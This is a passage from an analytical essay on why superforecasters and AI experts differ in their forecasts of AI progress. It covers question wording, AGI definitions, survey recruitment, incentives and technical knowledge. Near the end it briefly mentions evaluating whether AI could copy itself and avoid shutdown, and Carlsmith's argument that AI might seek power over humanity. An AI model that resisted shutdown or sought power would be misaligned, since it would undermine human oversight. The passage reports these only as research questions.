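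Some other forecasts fit this explanation. Superforecasters expected AI to have less effect than experts did on deaths from infectious diseases, and preventing those deaths requires clinics and supply chains as well as new medicines. In the economic survey, superforecasters and AI experts gave the same median forecast, 19.5%, for AI's share of US electricity use in 2050 under rapid progress. A small number of companies can build data centres without waiting for most employers to reorganise.

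This explanation comes after the fact, and the drug forecasts may have a simpler one. If most drug companies come to use AI somewhere in their research, the share of drugs that count as AI-discovered depends heavily on how much AI must contribute for a drug to qualify. Superforecasters may have counted more drugs as AI-discovered.

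## Whether the two groups answer the same question

The date of AGI's arrival depends on how AGI is defined, just as whether a drug counts as AI-discovered depends on the definition used. Suppose two people agree that a laboratory will demonstrate AI that can do an accountant's job in 2031, that firms will find it reliable enough to use in 2035, and that it will cost less than an accountant in 2038. If one counts the demonstration as AGI and the other counts affordable, reliable use, their forecasts will be seven years apart even though they expect the same events. If experts tend to count the earlier event and superforecasters the later one, some of the gap between the groups comes from their definitions.

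### How far wording can move a forecast

People use "AGI" to mean at least three things: a technical capability, its deployment in working organisations, and the transformation of society that might follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, concludes that confusion between these meanings causes some, but not all, of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

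Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation*. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Much of the 69-year difference therefore seems to come from whether respondents pictured single tasks or whole jobs.

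Even when the definition stays the same, how researchers frame a question can shift the median forecast by 10 to 15 years, as large as the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament.

### The definitions compared

The table compares two questions from the XPT with the AGI question that LEAP's panel answered in 2026.

| | XPT: "advanced AI" | XPT: Bostrom affirms AGI | LEAP: AGI |
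|---|---|---|---|
| Required ability | Two-hour Turing test, questions from many fields, interview-level programming, one Atari game | Whatever convinces Bostrom | Outperform a professional in the top tenth, by 2025 standards |
| Breadth | All four in a single system | Bostrom's judgement | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Cost | No limit | No stated limit | At most five times the cost of human labour |
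| Availability | Publicly known test results | No stated requirement | On sale commercially |
| Who decides | Anyone who can check the tests | Bostrom | A majority of LEAP's panellists |

A laboratory demonstration could satisfy the XPT's definition of advanced AI but not LEAP's definition of AGI. LEAP's requirement that AI meet the standard in "every mainly non-physical occupation" probably delays the date of AGI the most. If AI met the standard in half of these occupations by 2032, in 95% by 2038, and in the last few only in 2047, the date of AGI would be 2047. The comparison with the top tenth of professionals delays the date further, because AI could replace many average workers before it reached that level.

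Other clauses make LEAP's definition easier to meet. It leaves out physical work, and gains in human productivity after 2025 don't raise the standard AI must meet. Its cost limit would also let a system qualify as AGI while costing several times as much as the workers it outperformed. The majority vote could make the date later if panellists were slow to agree that AGI had arrived, or earlier if they overlooked a few occupations that AI still did badly.

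In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute also describes the same question as when AI will outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but doing so on the vast majority of tasks overall is a looser requirement than doing so on 90% of tasks in every occupation. A reader who sees only the footnote could misunderstand what the panel forecast.

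The XPT's definition requires one system to pass all four tests, and somebody has to run them, which can cause delays that have little to do with ability. Hadshar quotes a team that doubted any developer would aim for exactly this combination, and thought that winning at *Montezuma's Revenge* might not be a priority for a system that could do much more. Another team pointed out that the question might never resolve if researchers moved on to a different game. A forecaster with these worries could give a late date while expecting the abilities much sooner. But the quotations come from team summaries, which don't show whether superforecasters worried about this more than experts did.

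Different definitions clearly can lead to different forecasts from one set of questions to another. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 20.5% that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, and 75% by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives about 42% for 2070. In the follow-up survey, which tied AGI to the full replacement of human labour or an equally large change, their median for 2070 was 13%. For experts of all kinds, the same calculation gives about 61% for 2070 on the Bostrom question, compared with a median of 25% in the follow-up.

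Changing the question lowered the figures by about 29 percentage points for superforecasters and 36 for experts, while the two groups differed by only 12 to 19 points. The comparison is rough because the follow-up had many more respondents and didn't reward accuracy. Still, superforecasters gave the lower figure under both definitions, which is hard to explain by the definitions alone.

### The error in LEAP's scenario question

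LEAP's first wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, almost the same as those in the later economic survey. The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, but the original report by Murphy and colleagues stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a forecast that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks rapid progress is.

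Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%. A second forecaster gives rapid progress a 5% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. Their answers are almost the same, although the first forecaster considers rapid progress four times as likely as the second does.

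FRI asked about the panel because nobody can measure objectively which scenario has come true, but a vote in 2030 gives a result to score the forecasts against. After the criticism, FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will consider the rapid scenario the closest match.

The correction fixed the description, but it could not show which question people had answered. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted giving a probability for the scenario itself. The rationales that Murphy and colleagues published suggest that others did too. One participant defended a forecast by giving AGI about a 35% chance by the end of 2030, which is a prediction about AI rather than about how the panel will vote. Another expected people to remain divided about AI's abilities whatever those abilities were, which is relevant to the vote.

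This confusion could distort the gap if the groups made the mistake at different rates. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, and experts gave it 23%. Suppose, as before, that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if that scenario happened and 10% would choose it otherwise. If only the experts answered the question as written, their 23% would correspond to a probability of about 19%, and the gap would shrink from nine points to five. If only the superforecasters did, their 14% would correspond to about 6%, and the gap would grow to 17 points.

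Under other assumptions about how the panel votes, the first case could reverse the gap. But the second case seems more likely, because superforecasters have more practice at reading the exact terms of a question. Karger and colleagues also avoided the confusion by asking for probabilities, and superforecasters still considered rapid progress less likely than AI experts did. The misreported question is therefore weak evidence about the size of the gap, but it probably did not create the gap.

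### How slow the "slow" scenario was

The scenario names caused a separate problem. In the "slow" scenario, AI can write a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as a major label's release, plan and book a week's family holiday, and match a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. Robots in some homes can make coffee, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help.

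No option described less progress than the "slow" scenario. The instructions told participants to choose the closest match, so anyone who expected AI to stagnate after 2025 had to favour "slow", as did people who expected everything it described. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless summarised the scenario as progress levelling off close to current capabilities. One critic thought it described something close to AGI, while an FRI researcher replied that other people believed AI had already achieved it. Superforecasters' greater weight on "slow" in the economic survey is therefore not a forecast of stagnation.

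The boundary between the moderate and rapid scenarios was also unclear. One LEAP participant reasoned that, if the trend in METR's time horizons continued, AI would be able to do software tasks that take people weeks or months by 2030, and considered this moderate progress. Another used the same trend to predict systems that could do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s, and cited this as a reason to expect rapid progress. They disagreed at least partly about how to label the same ability.

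### Testing whether the groups read the same words differently

Both groups in a survey see the same text, so ambiguous wording can explain the gap between them only if the groups tend to interpret it differently. The clearest example in the rationales is from the METR–FRI pilot, where experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did.

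A less obvious case is in the XPT's follow-up survey, which asked about the same growth threshold twice. One question asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which world output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak. Another asked, without using that term, whether output would ever grow this much by 2100. The 2100 forecast should be at least as high, since it also covers the years up to 2070.

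| Median chance of growth above 15% | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, described as "transformative AI" | 3.8% | 15% |
| By 2100, described only as growth | 3% | 5% |

Both groups' answers are inconsistent, but the specialists' are much more so. The specialists rated the event three times as likely when the question used the term "transformative AI", even though that version covered 30 fewer years. They were probably responding to what the term usually suggests as well as to the stated definition. The gap between the groups was 11 percentage points with the term and two without it, so most of the gap on this question came from the wording. However, the sample of specialists was small, and Hadshar reports no rationales that would confirm this explanation.

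Other misunderstandings don't clearly divide the groups. FRI dropped a LEAP question about how much class time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutors or teaching tools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. Participants also disagreed about AI's current level on the Technological Richter Scale. Some put it at 5 or 6, comparable to a successful consumer product, while others thought it had reached 8 in advanced economies, the same level as electricity. Murphy and colleagues attribute these views to people with low and high forecasts, not to superforecasters and experts.

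Superforecasters might give lower forecasts because they pay more attention to the conditions for a "yes". They do write longer rationales. In LEAP's first three waves, 47% of theirs were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. But careful reading doesn't always lead to a lower forecast. To decide whether a drug is AI-discovered, FRI planned to check whether the company's account of its research mentions at least one significant use of AI. Noticing how easily a drug could qualify would lead someone to give a higher forecast, and superforecasters did forecast higher than experts on this question. On the Millennium Prize question, which had strict conditions for a "yes", the two groups gave almost the same forecast for 2030.

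If the groups disagreed mostly because they interpreted the questions differently, the gap should be larger on vague questions than on precise ones. LEAP's results don't follow this pattern. The self-driving taxi question left little room for interpretation. It specified the level of automation, gave an estimate of the current share of trips, and named company reports as the main source for the answer. Yet the median expert's forecast for 2030 was two and a half times the median superforecaster's. On the Technological Richter Scale question, the groups' answers were nearly the same by 2026, even though the scale is so subjective that FRI never intended to resolve the question.

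Forecasts could match even if people interpreted the question differently, because the effects of those differences could cancel out. In wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people disagreed deeply in their rationales even where their forecasts pointed in the same direction. Some saw high company valuations and data centre construction as signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to increase companies' revenues without adding staff. Close agreement on a vague question is therefore weaker evidence of shared beliefs, but this doesn't explain the large gap on taxis.

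Differences in how the two groups interpreted the question may account for more of the gap in forecasts that assume rapid AI progress. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so an AI expert could imagine systems far beyond it while a superforecaster imagined ones that barely met it. This could help explain why AI experts expected faster growth under that scenario, but not why they also expected AI to assist with more work hours when the question assumed no scenario.

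In some rationales, forecasters attribute their disagreement to how they forecast. One XPT team, discussing when advanced AI would arrive, wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they extended very recent trends or took a longer view of AI's history, with its many failed predictions. A clearer definition would not have settled that difference. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

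## Who is counted as an expert

Even if everyone interpreted the questions the same way, experts might expect faster change than superforecasters for two reasons. People who work with AI may see evidence of its progress before others do, in which case superforecasters should probably move towards the experts. Or people who already expect fast progress may be more likely to go into AI and to answer surveys about it. The experts' median would then partly reflect whom the researchers recruited.

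### Invitations and replies

The XPT's experts had strong links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long treated advanced AI as a major risk. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in the movement took powerful AI seriously well before the public did, so forecasts will probably be higher in a survey that includes many of them.

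This difference in attendance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the follow-up survey, experts of all kinds gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2070 and superforecasters gave 13%. If these were averages and the same attendance rates applied, attendance could explain the full 12-point difference only if attendees' forecasts were about 36 points higher than everyone else's (0.33 × 36 ≈ 12). Attendance also doesn't prove bias, since some people may have joined the movement after studying AI and concluding that it was advancing fast.

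Selection effects were probably stronger in the 2025 pilot. METR notes that all eight experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science. People who expect little from AI have less reason to spend time forecasting it. The experts' higher forecasts of threefold acceleration are therefore weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers in general believe.

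Researchers invited a wider range of experts to the larger surveys, but most didn't take part. In the table, the LEAP figures come from Murphy and colleagues, and the economic survey figures come from Karger and colleagues.

| Group | People on the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| LEAP: economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| LEAP: AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
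| LEAP: AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| LEAP: superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |
| Economic survey: all experts | 4,866 | 147 | 3.0% |
| Economic survey: superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 70% |

The LEAP rows group experts by how FRI first identified them. They add up to 280 rather than 339, probably because they leave out people whom other invitees recommended. In the economic survey, the researchers later excluded 26 of the 147 experts for not meeting their criteria.

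A survey with a 3% response rate can severely misrepresent experts' views. Suppose 200 of 1,000 experts expect very fast change. If 6% of them reply and only 2% of the others do, the survey gets 12 replies from the first group and 16 from the second. People who expect very fast change then make up 43% of respondents, although they are only 20% of the experts. With a 70% response rate, they would make up only 29% of respondents even if all of them replied.

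For LEAP, FRI collected information about the people it invited as well as those who took part. About 14% of invitees had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of respondents, which implies that people with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as others. FRI defined ties broadly, counting anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received money linked to the movement. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

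Murphy and colleagues then reweighted the answers so the respondents resembled the invitees in these and other ways, such as age and experience. This cut the weight of people with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12% and raised that of staff at leading companies from 8% to 16%. The median change in the experts' forecasts was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations.

This is fairly good evidence that LEAP's main results don't depend on who replied, but it doesn't show that either trait is unrelated to people's forecasts. If both groups expect faster progress than other experts do, the effects of giving less weight to one and more to the other would partly cancel out. Reweighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how exciting an economist finds AI.

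The groups in the economic survey also differed greatly in age. About 12% of the policy professionals and 7% of the industry professionals were 45 or older, compared with roughly two thirds or more of the superforecasters. Older people have lived through more periods of excitement about AI that ended in disappointment, which could make them better at recognising hype or slower to notice real progress. The survey had too few older AI experts to separate the effects of age and expertise.

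### Comparing the panels

If selection causes much of the gap, panels that recruit experts more broadly should show a smaller one, and at first sight they do. LEAP drew on highly cited authors, leading economists, and staff from companies and think tanks, and its experts differed only modestly from superforecasters. In the pilot, by contrast, the experts' medians for extreme events were at least 36 times as high as the superforecasters'.

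But the pilot asked about far more extreme outcomes than LEAP did, and the XPT took place three years before LEAP, so the smaller gap can't all be attributed to recruitment. A fair test would ask experts recruited in different ways the same question at the same time.

The closest thing to such a test came in February 2026, when LEAP's panel answered the scenario question from the economic survey. The table shows each group's median probability of rapid AI progress by 2030.

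| Group | Economic survey, Oct 2025–Feb 2026 | LEAP, Feb–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |

FRI recruits superforecasters from much the same pool each time, so the later date probably explains most of their five-point rise. AI experts' median rose by eight points and economists' by ten. If the later date affected everyone equally, different recruitment added about three points to AI experts' median and five to economists'. The whole gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the first survey was only five points.

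The choice of experts can therefore matter a good deal, but broader recruitment doesn't always shrink the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. Here the gap was larger in LEAP, at eight points.

### Whether people closer to AI expect faster change

Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of every pair of LEAP's four kinds of expert and found a statistically significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. This is some evidence against the idea that working near the technology makes people expect faster progress. If it did, industry staff and computer scientists should forecast more progress than economists do.

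The tests detected differences between kinds of expert in 8% of comparisons, and between experts and superforecasters in 31%. Small samples are only part of the reason for the lower figure, because the tests were nearly as sensitive in both cases. A difference between 76 computer scientists and 76 industry staff is significant when Cliff's delta reaches about 0.18, compared with about 0.16 for 339 experts and 60 superforecasters.

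Even with this total, one pair of groups could really have disagreed. If the other five pairs differed only as often as chance would produce, they would account for about 17 of the significant results. The remaining 15 would all come from that one pair, and its two groups would then disagree on more than a fifth of the forecasts.

"Industry" is also a loose measure of closeness to the most advanced systems. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. An engineer at a start-up that builds products on another company's model may not see a new system before the public does. The result counts against the idea that people expect faster change simply because they work on AI, but it can't show how seeing unreleased systems affects forecasts.

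The economic survey hadn't included LEAP's computer scientists as a group. In February 2026, their median probability of rapid progress was 15%, the same as the superforecasters' and lower than the economists' 20%. But if rapid progress did happen, they expected the US economy to grow by 5.0% a year in the five years to 2030, while superforecasters expected 3.5% and economists 3.0%.

Technical expertise therefore didn't make the computer scientists more confident about rapid progress, but they expected more growth from it than the economists did. Knowing how AI systems work is little help in predicting how fast firms will invest or reorganise, so their higher growth forecasts aren't necessarily better.

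The XPT provides another test, because its experts could share what they knew with the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views on threats to humanity. If the experts' views had rested on evidence they could share, the superforecasters should have moved towards them. The evidence may have been unpersuasive, the two sides may have interpreted the same evidence differently, or the most important evidence may have been confidential.

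### Company leaders and unpublished evidence

The heads of the leading AI companies are closer to the newest systems than almost anyone in LEAP, and they predict much faster change. Murphy and colleagues quote Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That month Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029. Hassabis was more cautious, giving a range of five to ten years in August 2025.

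Amodei also said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, less than the 6.8% that the recent trend implied.

Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize Problems shows that such statements can contain useful information. LEAP panellists who gave AI a high chance of solving one of the problems often cited the remark. One quoted a report that a team of 20 people at Google DeepMind had worked discreetly on the Navier–Stokes problem for three years. Panellists with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

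Hassabis judged AI's mathematical ability better than the head of the institute that set the problems. But a rival company solved the Navier–Stokes problem first, so he may have been right because he understood how fast AI in general was improving, rather than because of his own team's private discoveries.

Companies hold many other kinds of unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared about its February 2026 risk report, including results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research and details of a survey on how staff used the company's models. Such information would help superforecasters predict acceleration, but they can't see it.

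In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at the company. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching its conclusions, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't fully check METR's reasoning and have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

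This supports the idea that insiders know more, but they don't necessarily agree on what their evidence means. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

People can also misjudge what is happening in their own work. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report, it found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's early 2025 randomised trial, for example, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them about 19% slower.

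Unpublished evidence doesn't always suggest that AI is speeding up its own development, either. When Anthropic's Mythos model improved faster than the earlier trend, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI help. It said this was the evidence it was least able to support in public.

### Incentives

Leaders of AI companies have reasons to predict fast progress, since such predictions help them attract investors, customers and staff. One LEAP panellist discounted their claims about mathematics as "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". How much to discount such claims depends on what the leaders would have said if progress had been slow.

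Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, and a company's leader then announces that it will. If the leader would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise the probability only to 14%. If the leader would say it only 10% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise the probability to 50%. Two people who start with the same forecast can therefore react very differently to the same announcement because they disagree about how reliable the speaker is.

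Companies can also have reasons to play down acceleration, because evidence of it may trigger stricter requirements under their own safety policies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August 2026 report. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In this case, the outside evaluator suspected more acceleration than the company had acknowledged.

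Financial interests are a poor explanation for LEAP's overall gap. More than three quarters of its experts worked outside the AI industry, and those inside it gave forecasts much like the rest. Professional incentives are harder to rule out. A policy researcher may find it easier to fund work on AI if people expect AI to transform society, while an economist who predicts unprecedented growth may look foolish to colleagues.

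FRI tries to counter such pressures by paying for accuracy, but this works best on questions that resolve soon. Someone who overstates growth in 2050 won't receive a bad score for decades.

### The selection of superforecasters

Superforecasters earned their title through accuracy, so their views on AI played no part. But the questions they answered may have favoured people who expect little to change, because over a few months most leaders stay in office and most wars that people fear don't begin.

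Suppose one forecaster gives every possible event a 5% chance and another gives every event 15%. If 5% of the events happen, the first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.095 and the second's is 0.115, where lower is better. If 30% happen, the first scores 0.545 and the second 0.465. Choosing forecasters by their scores in the first case would therefore select the one who does worse in the second.

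Real superforecasters clearly responded to news rather than just giving low numbers. The elite teams' forecasts became much more accurate between a question's first week and its last, which could not have happened without revisions. This doesn't show, however, how well they would recognise a lasting change in the pace of technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that superforecasters' record of accuracy is over short time horizons. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find. The same difficulty applies to forecasts of economic growth in 2050, because nobody can check their accuracy yet.

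The superforecasters' high response rates don't make them representative of good forecasters either. They began as volunteers for a tournament about world events, and Karger and colleagues used existing connections to find the 54 they invited. Anyone who had lost interest in such studies years earlier might never have been invited, in which case their absence wouldn't lower the response rate.

Superforecasters also have professional incentives, though money is probably not the main one. FRI pays them $1,000 for a full year of LEAP surveys and pays experts $2,000, yet the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. Superforecasters' standing depends on a reputation for accuracy, which a dramatic forecast that fails may damage more than a cautious one that fails along with everyone else's. This could lower their forecasts of explosive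 growth. Even so, between 2025 and 2026 they raised their forecasts of AI's overall impact by about twice as much as the experts did.

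## Whether superforecasters lack technical knowledge

Superforecasters may expect slow change because they haven't looked at the published evidence of AI progress. AI companies keep some evidence private, but they and outside researchers publish much more, including estimates of what it costs to train a large model, how quickly algorithms have become more efficient, and what current systems can do. This explanation requires that superforecasters know less about such facts than experts do, and that learning them would raise their forecasts. It might not, because someone can know about a trend and still doubt that it will last.

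### Forecasts of spending and algorithms

Participants in the XPT forecast two quantities that help determine how fast AI improves: spending on computing power for the largest training run, and the efficiency of algorithms. Hadshar compared their forecasts with figures that Epoch AI published in May 2023 as inputs to a model of when transformative AI will arrive. The experts in this comparison include specialists of all kinds, and about a third of them worked on neither AI nor existential risk in general.

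In the table, the spending after eight years comes from applying each range of growth rates to the starting figure above it.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Growth in spending per year | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% |
| Spending after eight years | $57–81 million | $93–250 million | $624 million–$10.8 billion |
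| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.6–4.5 times |
| Median year of transformative AI in Epoch's model | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

Superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost less than Epoch thought developers were already spending in 2023. This is the clearest sign in the tournament that they were missing a fact about current systems. But their low starting point matters much less than their low growth rates. Even if they had started from $60 million, spending would have reached only $99–138 million after eight years at the growth rates they expected.

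The second *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of the largest runs at about $500 million in early 2026. If spending grew from $35 million at 11% a year, it would not reach that level until about 2050.

The growth rates are not fully comparable. The tournament's figures are averages for 2024 to 2050, while Epoch's highest rate could not last nearly that long. At 91.4% a year, $60 million would grow to more than $1 quadrillion in 26 years, over ten times the world's annual output. A forecaster who expected rapid growth until 2030 and very little afterwards would have a low average. Even so, 11% a year amounts to only a 15-fold rise over the whole period, however early the growth comes.

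Epoch also drew on research published after the tournament closed. The experts in the tournament are therefore a fairer comparison, and they made much the same mistake. Their lowest growth rate was below the superforecasters' lowest, and their highest would still leave spending after eight years at less than half of Epoch's lowest figure. The experts' spending forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and closer to the truth. Group discussion then made the experts' forecasts worse by lowering them, while the superforecasters' rose slightly.

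The teams' rationales suggest that many forecasters knew the trends and expected them to end. Some cited OpenAI's finding that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard had become 44 times as efficient in seven years, a doubling every 16 months. If that trend continued, efficiency would grow about 1.7 times a year, the top of the experts' range and above the superforecasters'. One team argued that such rapid improvement usually falls back towards the average. Another noticed that nobody had submitted new results to OpenAI's public record of efficiency gains, and inferred that researchers had lost interest.

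One team calculated that, on the trend of earlier years, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost $0.2–1.5 billion. GPT-3, a 2020 model, cost an estimated $4.6 million, so the team concluded that costs had flattened out. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the need for spending. Several teams cited Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model whose results showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data they used. The teams inferred that a shortage of text would limit larger training runs.

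People who had ignored the field would not have made these arguments, although the team summaries don't show which came from superforecasters. The teams were also working from published systems, which were out of date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, but did not release it until March 2023. People outside the company and its partners could not have known this, however much technical knowledge they had.

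Epoch's model predicts transformative AI 13 years later with superforecasters' technical forecasts than with experts', mostly because superforecasters expected slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. In the tournament, the two groups' direct forecasts of advanced AI were 14 years apart. Technical forecasts may therefore account for much of the difference in dates, though the model and the tournament covered different events.

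The two groups' different inputs to the model explain much less of their disagreement over economic growth. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters' own median forecast, which defined transformative AI as growth above 15% in a year, was only 3.75%. With the experts' inputs, the model gives 65%, and the experts' own median was 16%. Switching to the experts' inputs therefore raises the model's probability by about a quarter, whereas the experts' own forecast was more than four times the superforecasters'. Most of the superforecasters' scepticism about explosive growth must have come from something else, such as doubt about the model or about what capable AI would do to an economy.

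### Two months of argument

Informing forecasters and seeing whether their forecasts change is one way to test whether ignorance explains those forecasts. After FRI published the XPT's results in July 2023, some readers suspected that superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying about AI. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, suggested that a couple of months was too short for even a smart person to absorb it while discussing a dozen other questions.

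FRI had already run a project that bears on this suspicion, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. It brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people "concerned" about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The main question was whether AI would, by 2100, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

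The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy arguing that this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

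The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of these small changes had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because both sides could state the other's best arguments. When the skeptics listed reasons for concern, they included the speed of recent progress. One wrote that AI had advanced much faster than expected and that there was reason to think this would continue. This skeptic knew about the trend and still gave catastrophe a very low probability.

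Some skeptics admitted that they lacked technical knowledge. When asked to forecast the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power, one wrote "completely outside of my area of expertise", and another relied on crude estimates of current trends. But this doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement over risk. The researchers looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would be expected to change people's minds. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

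Any crux will look weak to a forecaster whose initial probability is near zero. A forecaster at 0.1% cannot consistently assign more than a one-in-ten chance to later moving to 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts must equal their current one.

The project is only indirect evidence about speed. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They could still have disagreed widely about timing, since one person might have expected such AI in 2035 and another in 2085. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Differences in knowledge of present systems can hardly explain a gap of four centuries between groups that agree about what AI will be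 able to do by 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to more general beliefs. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open whether trust in theoretical arguments makes people better or worse at forecasting.

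The way FRI chose the skeptics limits how far the result applies to other superforecasters. The skeptics had all given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT, so superforecasters whom the tournament had persuaded would not have qualified. The skeptics also read mainly arguments for AI's importance, and a course on training costs and benchmark results might have affected them differently.

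Skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. Improvements in AI systems may have had a similar effect on forecasts of AI's overall impact. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters raised those forecasts more than experts did between 2025 and 2026, as the systems improved. Superforecasters may have started with less knowledge and caught up, or they may have been waiting for a kind of evidence that experts had not needed.

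### Superforecasters who know about AI

Comparing superforecasters who know a lot about AI with those who don't avoids some of these difficulties, because both groups have the same kind of forecasting record. In September 2022 Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to review a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which argues in six steps that AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Good Judgment labelled ten of the reviewers AI experts and eleven non-experts.

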